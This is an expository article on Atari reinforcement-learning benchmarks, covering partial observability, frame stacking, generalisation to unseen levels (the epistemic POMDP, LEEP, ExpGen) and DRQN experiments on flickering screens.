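# Partial observability and procedural variation in Atari-style reinforcement learning tests

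## How an Atari game is turned into a test of learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Since 2013, researchers have tested a large share of their learning methods on commercial games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent plays one game for millions of video frames, usually receiving only the picture and the score, and researchers then report the score it reaches.

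The picture on the screen usually leaves out part of what determines how the game continues, a condition that researchers call partial observability. Researchers tend to test an agent on the same game it practised, so a good score may come from a reliable skill, a memorised sequence of moves, or an accidental cue on the screen. To find out which, they hide or restore information and measure the effect on the score, or they vary the game by randomising its controls, levels or rules.

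### The console and the software around it

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced the software that turns these games into learning problems. The software is built around Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console closely enough to run the code from the original cartridges). A cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of code. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), less than one text message can hold, and draws a picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide, 60 times a second. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus a button, so a player has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible inputs.

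The environment also reads the score from the running game, gives the learning program the change in score as its reward, and detects when the game is over. One playthrough, from reset to game over, is an episode. In 2013 the emulator could already run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console, which makes very long training practical.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that someone else had designed, so that no experimenter could have shaped the task to suit a favourite method. They also wanted variety, and their own results cover 55 games. *Environments*, the current documentation from the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that now maintains the software, lists more than a hundred.

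An agent's score is only a rough measure of how well it plays. In Tennis and Double Dunk, none of the 2013 learning agents beat a policy of doing nothing, which never loses a point because it effectively never plays. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) adds that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal.

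### States, observations and policies

The state of a game is everything that determines what it does next. If an agent receives the full state at every step, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is a tuple (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *p*), where *S* is the set of states and *A* is the set of actions. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step, and *p* gives the probabilities of the starting states. The process is called "Markov" because, given *s* and *a*, the probability of *s*′ does not depend on the earlier history.

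A policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here written as a probability for each action in each state. The return is the total reward that follows. Most algorithms learn from a discounted version,

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

with γ a little below 1, so that points now count for more than points later. The score that researchers publish is the plain sum over an episode.

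A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has two further parts: a set *O* of observations and a function φ that produces an observation from the state. The agent receives *o* = φ(*s*), not *s* itself. Two different states can produce the same observation but require different actions, so the agent may need information from the past to choose between them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy may take the whole history of observations and actions as input, for example through a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of the past from step to step.

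The same Atari game is an MDP for an agent that reads the console's memory and a POMDP for an agent that receives one screen at a time. Machado and colleagues treat the 128 bytes of memory as the real state. The emulator also has registers and timers, but the memory and the joystick input are enough to work out what happens next. A single screen is not enough. For example, a still from Pong with the ball in mid-court doesn't show whether the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle or away from it.

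Bellemare and colleagues tested an agent that read the game's memory, and it did not outperform the agents that worked from images. In Zaxxon it averaged 304 points, while the best image-based method reached 3,365. They attribute this to the image showing structure that a learner cannot easily extract from the raw bits. An experiment that reveals hidden information in a different format therefore changes both what information the agent has and how easily the agent can use it.

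### One decision, step by step

Most Atari agents prepare their input the way the deep Q-network (DQN) did, which DeepMind published in its best-known form in 2015. DQN is a neural network that estimates the discounted return expected after each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for occasional random moves to explore.

In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. After the network selects "left", four things happen before it selects its next action.

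1. **Skip.** The emulator holds the joystick left for four frames. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60.
2. **Pool.** Of the four screens drawn in that time, the pipeline discards the first two and merges the last two, keeping the larger value at each pixel.
3. **Grey and shrink.** It drops the colour and reduces the merged image to 84 by 84 pixels.
4. **Stack.** It joins this image to the three that came before it. The network receives all four together, 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and from these it computes the next set of estimates.

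*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes this buffer of four small grey images as standard in the field. The frame skip varies a little more; Machado and colleagues found that both four and five were common.

The time the stack covers is easy to overestimate, because four images have only three gaps between them. Counting from frame 1, the images come from frames 3–4, 7–8, 11–12 and 15–16. The oldest ends at frame 4 and the newest at frame 16, so the stack spans 12 frames, or 0.2 seconds at 60 frames per second. Without skipping, four consecutive frames would span just a twentieth of a second.

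Pooling and stacking recover different kinds of missing information. The console could draw only a limited number of objects at once, so programmers often drew some of them on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of a 1970s television to keep them visible. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink for this reason. An agent with a skip of four and no pooling might receive only even-numbered frames, and would then never see an object drawn on odd-numbered frames. Stacking more images would not help, because they would all be even-numbered too. Pooling merges two neighbouring frames, so the object appears in the combined image. Machado and colleagues call this problem the most benign form of partial observability in the environment.

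Stacking recent frames lets the agent detect motion. One image shows where the Pong ball is, and a second makes it possible to work out the ball's direction and speed. The stack omits anything that happened more than about 0.2 seconds ago and left no trace on the screen. How much that matters depends on the game, and some experimenters make the problem worse on purpose, for instance by flickering, which blanks each screen with a set probability.

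### Why a high score is ambiguous

The original environment is deterministic. For any state and joystick input there is exactly one next state, so *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is 1 for that state and 0 for every other. Each episode also begins from the same position, so the same sequence of inputs always produces the same game. An agent can therefore score well with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions played regardless of what is on the screen. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, agents can reach state-of-the-art performance this way.

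In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, May 2026), a coding agent wrote programs to play 57 Atari games, with no neural network to train. One unattended run produced a program that scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game at which early learning agents failed. The program was a list of 86 scripted moves, which it executed largely without reacting to the game. Anyone can discover this by reading the program, whereas if a trained network had absorbed a similar list, they would see only the score.

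Some games contain their own random-number generators, which start from the state of the console, and the environment did not fully control them until 2021. The developers' announcement, *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, reports that 20% of supported games had some leftover randomness. In older experiments, these games were therefore unintentionally slightly less predictable than the literature assumed. To make games less predictable deliberately, researchers usually use sticky actions, which make the emulator occasionally repeat the previous action.

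The Farama Foundation now registers two versions of each game by default, one with sticky actions and one without, and both remain in use. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the versions without sticky actions for its 56 games. Two Atari scores from the same year may therefore come from tests that differ in whether they use sticky actions.

The other source of ambiguity is that training and testing take place on the same game. Kirk and colleagues single out Atari as a benchmark that evaluates a policy in exactly the environment where it was trained, a practice that would be unacceptable in supervised learning. In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues proposed separating the games used for tuning from those used for evaluation. They tuned their algorithms on five games and evaluated them on fifty others, with the agent learning each of the fifty from scratch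 before they scored it. This guards against algorithms that suit only a few games, but it doesn't test whether an agent that has learned Seaquest could cope with a slightly different version of it.

### Levels, seeds and three meanings of generalisation

To test for that, researchers need versions of a game that they can keep apart. A level is one particular instance of a game, with its own layout or starting conditions. Procedural generation means that an algorithm builds the levels from a random number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed normally gives a new one, so an experimenter can train on some seeds and hold back the rest. ("Seed" also refers to the number that starts the random events within a run, such as sticky actions. Kirk and colleagues keep the two uses apart.) In their notation the seed is a context *c*, fixed for the length of an episode,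 and the generalisation gap is

average return on training levels − average return on unseen levels.

A small gap is a good sign only if the agent also plays well, since an agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero. The gap is uninformative in the ordinary Atari test, where it is always zero because the two sets of levels are identical.

People use "generalisation" to mean at least three abilities. In older reinforcement learning, it meant coping with new situations in the same game, such as a ball arriving at an angle the agent never met in training. Any agent that reacts to the screen needs some of this ability, but one that replays a memorised sequence of moves has none, because one mistimed move can make the rest wrong.

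Generalization can also mean handling new levels from the same generator, much as an ordinary supervised-learning test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, is often used to test this. Its standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range.

The most demanding sense is coping with changed rules, where the test contains something that training never did. Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, which provide some of these changes ready-made. The Farama Foundation's list gives sixteen modes for Space Invaders and twelve for Breakout, but only one for Montezuma's Revenge. Since version 0.7, the environment has also let experimenters write directly to the console's memory, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), which allows changes the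 original designers never offered.

Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the next. For example, an agent may return the ball from every angle and still fail when the paddle changes size.

### Where Atari scores stand in 2026

Researchers usually convert raw scores to a human-normalised scale:

(agent − random play) / (human − random play).

A human-normalized score of 0 means no better than random play, and 1 means level with the human reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference values, which date from the DQN work. In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points and the professional human tester 30.5. Weng's coding agent produced a Breakout program that reaches the maximum of 864, or about 30 on this scale. In Pong, the references are −20.7 and 14.6, so a perfect 21 comes to just under 1.2. Breakout can therefore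 dominate an average over games, so careful authors report medians too.

The human reference is itself a choice. In Seaquest it is 42,054.7 points. The beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited in 2013 averaged 156.

According to CodeSOTA's *Atari Games*, a benchmark tracker, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games in the usual set in 2020. The games can still be a hard test, depending largely on how the agent is allowed to learn. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested an agent on ten games where progress has been slow. The agent learned from one copy of each game, with sticky actions on, for 200 million frames, which is still about 39 days of continuous play. It had the highest median score among agents of its kind, 0.69 on the human scale, but none of the agents compared scored above zero in Pitfall!.

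Specialist networks, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game, still outperform general-purpose models in most of the Atari games where the two have been compared. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models that read both images and text play 20 games, with the emulator paused while the models reasoned. They found matching specialists for 16 of the games, and the specialists ranked first in 14. The general-purpose models often misjudged which way an object was moving, even though they were given successive frames.

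Researchers also still use the games as a convenient and familiar test bench. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) used twelve of them to test whether an agent can learn as well from a much smaller store of past experience, a question that has little to do with Atari itself. The games suit that kind of work because there are many earlier results to compare with. The input pipeline has held up less well. Lintunen and Machado's agent still relies on stacked frames, and they list memory beyond frame stacking among the remaining improvements.

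## Theory: what a learner cannot know from the screen or from a few levels

An Atari agent can lack two kinds of information. The screen may leave out part of the current state, and the agent may not know which version of the game it is playing, because it practised on a few versions and now faces a new one. According to theory published since 2021, an agent on an unfamiliar level is in much the same position as one that cannot see the whole screen, even though unfamiliar levels look like a problem of generalisation and hidden state looks like a problem of memory.

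### One picture, two right answers

State aliasing occurs when two states look the same but require different actions. For example, a single frame of Pong might show the agent's paddle on the right and the ball in mid-court, level with the paddle. The ball could be travelling either up and to the right or down and to the right. If the paddle has to start moving now to arrive in time, moving up wins the point in the first state and loses it in the second, and moving down does the opposite.

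An agent that receives only this frame must treat both states alike. Suppose the states are equally common, and that a won point is worth +1 and a lost point −1. "Up" is then followed by +1 half the time and by −1 the other half, and so is "down", so the estimates of a network that learns from single frames settle near 0 for both actions. More training doesn't help, because 0 is the correct average over the two states. The agent loses half of these points whichever action it prefers.

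A frame stack distinguishes the two states, because an earlier image shows which way the ball has moved. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a robot with a camera. One image may show the robot's position but not its speed, which the robot needs to know to brake.

### How much of the past a game requires

Frame stacking began as a practical trick, and Efroni and colleagues supplied a theory for it. They study games in which the last *m* observations, together with the actions between them, determine the current state. They treat this whole window as a single state, called a megastate. The next megastate drops the oldest entry and adds the newest, so its probability depends only on the current megastate and the chosen action, which makes the game an MDP. Efroni and colleagues prove that the best policy for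 this MDP is also the best policy for the original game, so any algorithm designed for fully visible problems can be used.

Longer windows can require much more experience. With *A* available actions, some games of this kind require experience that grows at least as fast as *A*ᵐ, whatever the algorithm. For the Atari's 18 joystick inputs, *A*ᵐ is about 105,000 when *m* is 4 and 3.6 trillion when *m* is 10. These are worst cases, and Breakout was not designed to be one, but they are a reason not to make the stack very long just to be safe.

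How long does the window have to be for a particular game? Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give a way to measure it. The reward memory length of a game is the smallest *k* for which the last *k* observations, with the actions among them, predict the next reward as well as the full history does:

E[*r*ₜ | full history, *a*ₜ] = E[*r*ₜ | last *k* steps, *a*ₜ], for every history and every action.

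The transition memory length is the same idea applied to the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs no more memory than the larger of these two lengths. If both are at most *k*, a window of *k* steps is a megastate in the sense above, and a stack that covers it suffices. (Strictly, the window should include the agent's own actions, which the usual Atari stack omits.)

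The T-maze shows what happens when *k* is not fixed. The agent first sees a cue, such as an arrow pointing left or right. It then walks down a corridor of length *L* where every screen looks alike, and at the end it has to turn the way the arrow pointed. According to *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), the agent needs a stack of *L* + 2 observations, so a stack of four is enough for a corridor of length 2. In a longer corridor, the arrow drops out of the stack before the agent reaches the junction. The stacks for "left" and "right" are then identical, so the two states are aliased and the agent has to guess. A designer can lengthen the stack for any particular corridor, but no fixed length is always enough if the corridor grows with the episode.

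Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, sort ten small Atari-style games by whether the reward memory length is constant or grows with the episode. It is constant in their versions of Breakout, where the ball disappears, and Skittles, where the obstacles flicker. It grows in BattleShip, MineSweeper and Navigator, where the agent must build up a map. They conclude that frame stacking is enough for the games with a constant length but not for the others.

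Reward memory length alone can understate or overstate how much an agent needs to remember. Suppose the correct turn in the T-maze leads to a visible treasure room, and the agent scores for being in it. The current screen then predicts the reward perfectly, so the reward memory length is 1, but the agent still has to remember the arrow to find the room. The transition memory length reflects this need. In Delayed Catch, the game withholds all points until the end of the episode. The final reward depends on everything that happened, so the reward memory length is the whole episode, but Ni and colleagues find that the current screen is enough to choose well. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the memory a policy needs, and some games need far less.

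Ni and colleagues also judge that the standard Atari games require minimal memory, because they closely resemble MDPs and mostly give rewards immediately. This judgment covers the benchmark as a whole, so individual games may be exceptions. It helps explain why a stack of frames covering a fifth of a second worked for so many games for so long.

For games that do need more, there are alternatives to a longer stack. Ni and colleagues trained Transformers, networks that can draw on a long window of past inputs, to solve T-mazes in which the cue appeared 1,500 steps earlier. *Beyond Sliding Windows* proposes an agent that learns which image to discard. An ordinary stack always discards its oldest image, even if that image is the only one that matters, whereas this agent could keep the arrow and discard pictures of the corridor.

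### A family of levels as one decision problem

All of this concerns a single game with fixed rules. To describe many levels at once, researchers use a contextual MDP, which Kirk and colleagues define as a tuple

(*S*′, *A*, *O*, *R*, *T*, *C*, φ, *p*(*s*′ | *c*), *p*(*c*)).

This extends the earlier POMDP with *C*, the set of contexts, and *p*(*c*), the probability of drawing each one. *S*′ contains whatever changes during play, such as the positions of objects, and the full state is the pair (*s*′, *c*). The context, such as a level seed, can affect the starting position, the rules, the rewards and the picture. Each Procgen game is a contextual MDP, and an ordinary Atari test is a contextual MDP with only one context.

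An agent's observation may or may not include the context. When the context is hidden, two levels can produce the same screen but require different actions, just as two ball directions can. Including the context removes the ambiguity between levels, but the game may still be a POMDP because, for example, a single frame doesn't show the ball's direction.

The generalisation gap now has an exact form. Write *R*(π, *C*) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over levels drawn from the set *C*. Then

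GenGap(π) = *R*(π, *C*_train) − *R*(π, *C*_test).

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between training and test scores alongside the test score, not instead of it. Random play has no gap, and the gap can also look small because the test levels are easier than the training levels. If the two sets of levels use different scoring scales, the size of the gap means little.

The definition doesn't require the levels in a family to have anything in common. For example, the joystick could work normally on every training level and in reverse on every test level, in which case practice would make test performance worse. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that generalising requires further assumptions, such as that both sets of levels are drawn from the same source. Even that may not be enough to play every level perfectly. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*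 (2025) cites a 2023 proof that for some families no learner can determine the best policy for each individual level, and aims instead for a small average gap from optimal performance.

In the zero-shot test, the agent may not train on the test levels, but its policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. So it can try something, find that it fails, and try something else.

### How limited practice hides part of a visible game

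*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that training on a limited number of levels makes a game partly observable at test time, even if the screen shows the complete state.

Suppose an agent has mastered 200 levels. In all of them, the exit was behind the blue door, and the blue door was the one nearest a torch. "Take the blue door" and "take the door nearest a torch" fit these levels equally well. In a new level, the blue door is far from the torch. The screen shows everything an agent with wider experience would need to find the exit, but this agent can't tell which rule holds without trying a door.

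To make this precise, let *D* be everything the agent experienced in training, and let *M* be a complete specification of a game that might turn out to be the true one. *P*(*M* | *D*) is the probability of *M* given that experience. A policy's expected return on the test is then

E[*J*_M(π)], averaged over *M* drawn from *P*(*M* | *D*),

where *J*_M(π) is the return of π in game *M*. Now imagine a POMDP in which every episode begins with a hidden draw of *M* from this distribution, after which the agent plays *M* without learning which one came up. A policy's expected return in this POMDP is exactly the same quantity. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" meaning that the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. It follows that the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is the best policy for the test, given what the agent could have learned.

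Ordinary training optimizes performance on the training levels, where the agent can learn the right move for every state. A fully observable MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to learn how to recover from a wrong guess, and it discourages gathering information. For an agent that has memorized all 200 levels, a detour to read a signpost to the exit only wastes time, but on a new level that detour might be the best first move.

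Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an image-classification task. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten categories, and has to name the category. Each wrong answer loses the agent a point, and it guesses again from the same picture until a correct answer ends the episode. The picture determines the answer, so the task is fully observable by the usual definition.

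In one experiment, a DQN agent learned to classify a fixed set of pictures and could guess repeatedly at each one. On new pictures, it either got the answer right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. It was compared with two modified versions, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both modified versions did better than the original on new ones. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem because it gets only one guess, so the most probable answer is always the best choice.

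### Two doors

A smaller example shows how much memory and randomness help. A level has two doors. The exit is behind door A with probability 0.6 and otherwise behind door B, and the screen looks the same either way. Choosing the wrong door uses up one try and returns the agent to where it started.

Let a memoryless agent choose A with probability *q* on every try. If the exit is behind A, the agent needs 1/*q* tries on average, and if it is behind B, 1/(1 − *q*). The overall average is

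*T*(*q*) = 0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*).

*T* is smallest when *q*/(1 − *q*) = √(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.22, which gives *q* ≈ 0.55 and *T* ≈ 1.98. Ghosh and colleagues derive the general rule that the best memoryless policy picks each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right.

| Policy | Needs memory? | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | No | Unlimited: it never finishes in 40% of levels |
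| A or B with equal probability | No | 2.00 |
| A 60% of the time | No | 2.00 |
| A about 55% of the time | No | 1.98 |
| A first, then B | Yes | 1.40 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2. Ordinary training tends to produce the policy in the first row, which does much worse than a coin toss. Making the agent more certain doesn't fix this. Even if the exit were behind A in 999 levels out of 1,000, "always A" would never finish the remaining one, so its average would still be unlimited. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be almost certain to be optimal and still do worse on average than pressing buttons at random. Real episodes eventually end, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it. With a cap of 100 tries, "always A" in the original example uses 40.6 on average.

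A four-frame stack would show how fast the agent is moving as it approaches a door, but it would show which door the agent tried last only if that happened within the past 0.2 seconds. Walking back from a wrong door normally takes longer, so by the time the agent chooses again, its stack looks the same in a level with the exit behind A as in one with the exit behind B.

The benefit of memory is modest with two doors, but it can be much larger with a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent must pass through ten pairs of doors in a row. One door in each pair is correct, both are equally likely, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. A memoryless agent gets through on 1 run in 1,024, on average. An agent that remembers its mistakes needs at most 11 runs, because each failure reveals the correct door in one pair. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which applies the epistemic argument to reasoning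 in language models, proves that the expected return of an adaptive policy can be exponentially higher than that of the best memoryless one.

The 0.6 in this example could be the share of levels that have the exit behind A, or it could be the agent's degree of belief about one game whose rules it hasn't fully learned. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a distribution of tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. The tasks in meta-reinforcement learning actually differ, whereas the epistemic POMDP has one true game that the agent knows incompletely. The arithmetic for the doors is the same in both cases, but more training levels can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the agent's incomplete knowledge.

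### From the argument to an algorithm

Nobody can calculate *P*(*M* | *D*) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with LEEP, an algorithm that trains several networks, each on a different subset of the training levels. When the networks agree, the training levels probably provide enough information to choose an action, but when they disagree, the agent should hedge.

LEEP hedges by giving each action the highest probability that any of the networks assigns to it, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. If one network puts 0.9 on door A and another puts 0.8 on door B, the agent chooses A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. A penalty during training pulls each network towards this combined policy, so that they differ only where their training levels favour different actions. The combined policy has no memory, so it resembles the 55% mixture in the table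 and can't carry out "A first, then B".

Ghosh and colleagues reported significant gains on Procgen with LEEP. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later compared LEEP with PPO, a standard algorithm, on all 16 Procgen games, training on 200 levels of each. In Maze, LEEP reached the goal on 66% of unseen levels and PPO on 56%. In Heist, where the agent also has to find keys, the figures were 45% and 24%. PPO's result in Heist is below the benchmark's reference for trivial play, which takes no skill, much as the theory predicts for a policy that commits too firmly.

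On 13 of the 16 games, however, LEEP scored below PPO, and in several of them it failed to learn even the training levels. In Miner, LEEP averaged 1.9 points in training and 1.1 on unseen levels, while PPO averaged 11.3 and 7.8. LEEP's generalisation gap was therefore much smaller than PPO's (0.8 against 3.5), although it played far worse. LEEP's low scores were partly due to slow learning. After twice as much training, it led in five of the ten games that Zisselman and colleagues re-tested. The evidence supports hedging in mazes, where wandering does the agent little harm, but does not show that LEEP is a better algorithm in general.

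Zisselman and colleagues also measured disagreement but changed how the agent responds to it. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten networks to score points and a separate recurrent network only to visit as much of the level as possible. When enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent explores for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where the ten agree again. ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes and 74% of unseen Heist levels. When the researchers replaced the exploring network with random actions, success in Maze fell to 62%, so deliberate exploration accounts for most of the improvement.

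Adding a recurrent layer to PPO to give it memory did not help it solve unseen mazes. Its success rate was 54%, slightly lower than without the layer. A further experiment suggests why. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, leaving only the agent's own position on the screen, and trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes. It learned to solve 85% of them but did no better than a random policy on new mazes. It had apparently learned to recognise each training maze from its own movements and then follow a memorised route. The epistemic argument shows that the best policy for new levels often needs memory, but an agent trained only to score on old levels can use its memory to recognise those levels instead.

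### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

The central result holds if the true game is drawn from the agent's prior distribution. If the prior rules out the true game, for instance because the exit is a trapdoor and the prior includes only doors, the policy that is optimal under that prior may never find the exit. LEEP and ExpGen have a practical version of this weakness. All their networks learn from the same pool of levels, so a misleading cue that appears in every level will mislead every network. The networks will then agree on a wrong answer, and nothing will prompt the agent to hedge or explore.

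The examples also let the agent try again. If the first wrong door ended the episode, memory would not help, and "always A" would be the best policy, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 51% for the 55% mixture. Atari games fall between these cases, since many give the player a few lives. Zisselman and colleagues raise the same concern about safety, arguing that an agent should be careful about exploring at test time where one wrong action can cause a disaster.

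Some recent theory is about getting more out of the training levels, so that the agent has less to find out during the test. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) study distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a trained agent. Under certain assumptions, they prove a limit on how much worse the imitator can do on unseen levels. Their result supports training several imitators on as much varied data from the training levels as possible. In their experiments, such an ensemble generalised significantly better than the original agent, even where the assumptions did not hold.

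Another approach relies on similarity between levels. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that rules and rewards change smoothly with the context, and approximates the change around a training context with a straight line. The method can then use experience in one context to estimate what would happen in nearby ones, and train on those estimates. This suits a context that is a physical quantity, such as the width of the paddle in Breakout, where practice at one width would help a learner with slightly wider or narrower paddles. It doesn't suit a level seed, which is only a label for the generator. Levels 500 and 501 need not be similar, so the method can't use experience in one to estimate the other.

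## Experiments that hide parts of the Atari screen

Researchers can test how an agent uses past observations by hiding some of what appears on the screen. In Atari research, they have mostly done this by blanking screens at random. They then compare agents that receive a stack of recent images with agents that have a recurrent network.

### The deep recurrent Q-network

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) changed DQN as little as they could. DQN passes its four stacked images through three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as a paddle or a moving ball. The first fully connected layer combines these patterns, and the last layer produces one estimate for each action. Hausknecht and Stone replaced the first fully connected layer with a recurrent layer of the same size, gave the network one image at a time, and called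 the result the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN).

The recurrent layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM). At each step it receives the patterns from the current image and its summary of earlier images, and learned gates control how much of the old summary it keeps. The convolutional layers process only one image at a time, so they can't detect the speed of the ball in Pong, and the LSTM has to estimate it.

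For each training update, the program picks a random past episode and a random starting point within it. It sets the summary to zero, runs the network over ten consecutive steps (about two-thirds of a second of play), and uses the errors to adjust the weights through all ten. Hausknecht and Stone also tried training on whole episodes from the beginning, which gave similar scores. During a game, the network can keep updating the summary for longer, but training on ten steps makes it hard for the network to learn to remember anything from more than ten steps earlier.

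### Flickering Pong and the length of the stack

Hausknecht and Stone believed that four frames already made the usual Atari games fully observable, so they created Flickering Pong to hide information from the agent. At each step, the agent receives either the whole screen or a blank one, with equal probability, while the game continues as normal.

To work out the ball's direction and speed, an agent needs at least two visible images. A stack of *n* images has 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of visible and blank. One of these patterns has no visible image and *n* of them have exactly one, so

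*P*(at least two visible) = 1 − (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ.

| Images in the stack | Time from oldest to newest | Chance of at least two visible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 seconds | 68.75% |
| 8 | 0.47 seconds | 96.5% |
| 10 | 0.6 seconds | 98.9% |

An agent can't measure the ball's motion at nearly a third of its decisions with the usual stack of four images, compared with about one in 93 with a stack of ten. Two visible images are not always enough, since the ball may have bounced between them, but the longer stack removes most of the difficulty.

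For this reason Hausknecht and Stone compared DRQN with a DQN that had a ten-image stack, which covers as much history as DRQN sees in training. In Flickering Pong, DRQN averaged 12.1 points and DQN −9.9, on a scale from −21 to 21. However, they do not give DQN's stack length beside these scores, and beating a four-image DQN would be much less impressive.

They also looked for the images that most strongly activated individual parts of each network. In the ten-image DQN, some convolutional filters responded to the ball moving in a particular direction. In DRQN, single LSTM units responded to events such as the agent missing the ball or the ball bouncing off a wall, even though the network received only one image at a time.

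### Ten games, with and without flicker

Pong was an exception. The table gives average scores for all the games, with full screens and with half of the screens blank.

| Game | DRQN, full | DQN, full | DRQN, flicker | DQN, flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
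| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

With full screens, only two of the nine differences were statistically significant. DRQN scored far higher in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and far lower in Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). With flicker, DRQN scored significantly higher in Pong and significantly lower in Beam Rider.

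In Frostbite, the player jumps across rows of drifting ice to build an igloo, then enters it to finish the level. DRQN's score jumped after about 12,000 episodes because it discovered how to finish the first level reliably. One lucky discovery could produce a lead of that size without any advantage in memory, and the lead disappeared under flicker.

In Asteroids, both agents scored about as much with half the screens blanked as with every screen visible. A game in which blanking doesn't lower scores can't be used to tell which agent handles it better, so several of these ten games are of little use for testing memory.

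Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking images but gives no systematic advantage in learning to play. It was also slower to train, with one backward pass taking 77 milliseconds for DRQN, compared with 14 for a DQN with four images and 27 for one with ten. Giving the recurrent network a stack of four images as well did not raise its scores.

### Changing the visibility after training

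DRQN did have an advantage when the amount of visible information changed between training and testing. Hausknecht and Stone took the best agents from the nine ordinary games and tested them with increasing flicker, without further training. Both kinds of agent lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share at every level of flicker.

In this test, the agent must cope with both missing information and blank images, which it never saw in training. It could therefore fail because the blanks disrupt its network, even if it could in principle have remembered where the ball was. The measure is also rough because it averages the percentage of the original score that each agent kept, which is hard to interpret in Ice Hockey or Double Dunk, where the original scores were negative.

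Hausknecht and Stone report the reverse test for Pong only. They trained DRQN with half the screens blank, then tested it with fewer blank screens. Its score rose steadily with visibility and was nearly perfect when every screen was visible. The network's play was therefore not limited to the flicker rate used in training.

### Adding the agent's own actions

The usual stack of Atari frames does not include the agent's own actions, and this omission matters more when the screen flickers. If the screen goes blank just after the agent moves its paddle up, that action is the best available evidence of where the paddle is now.

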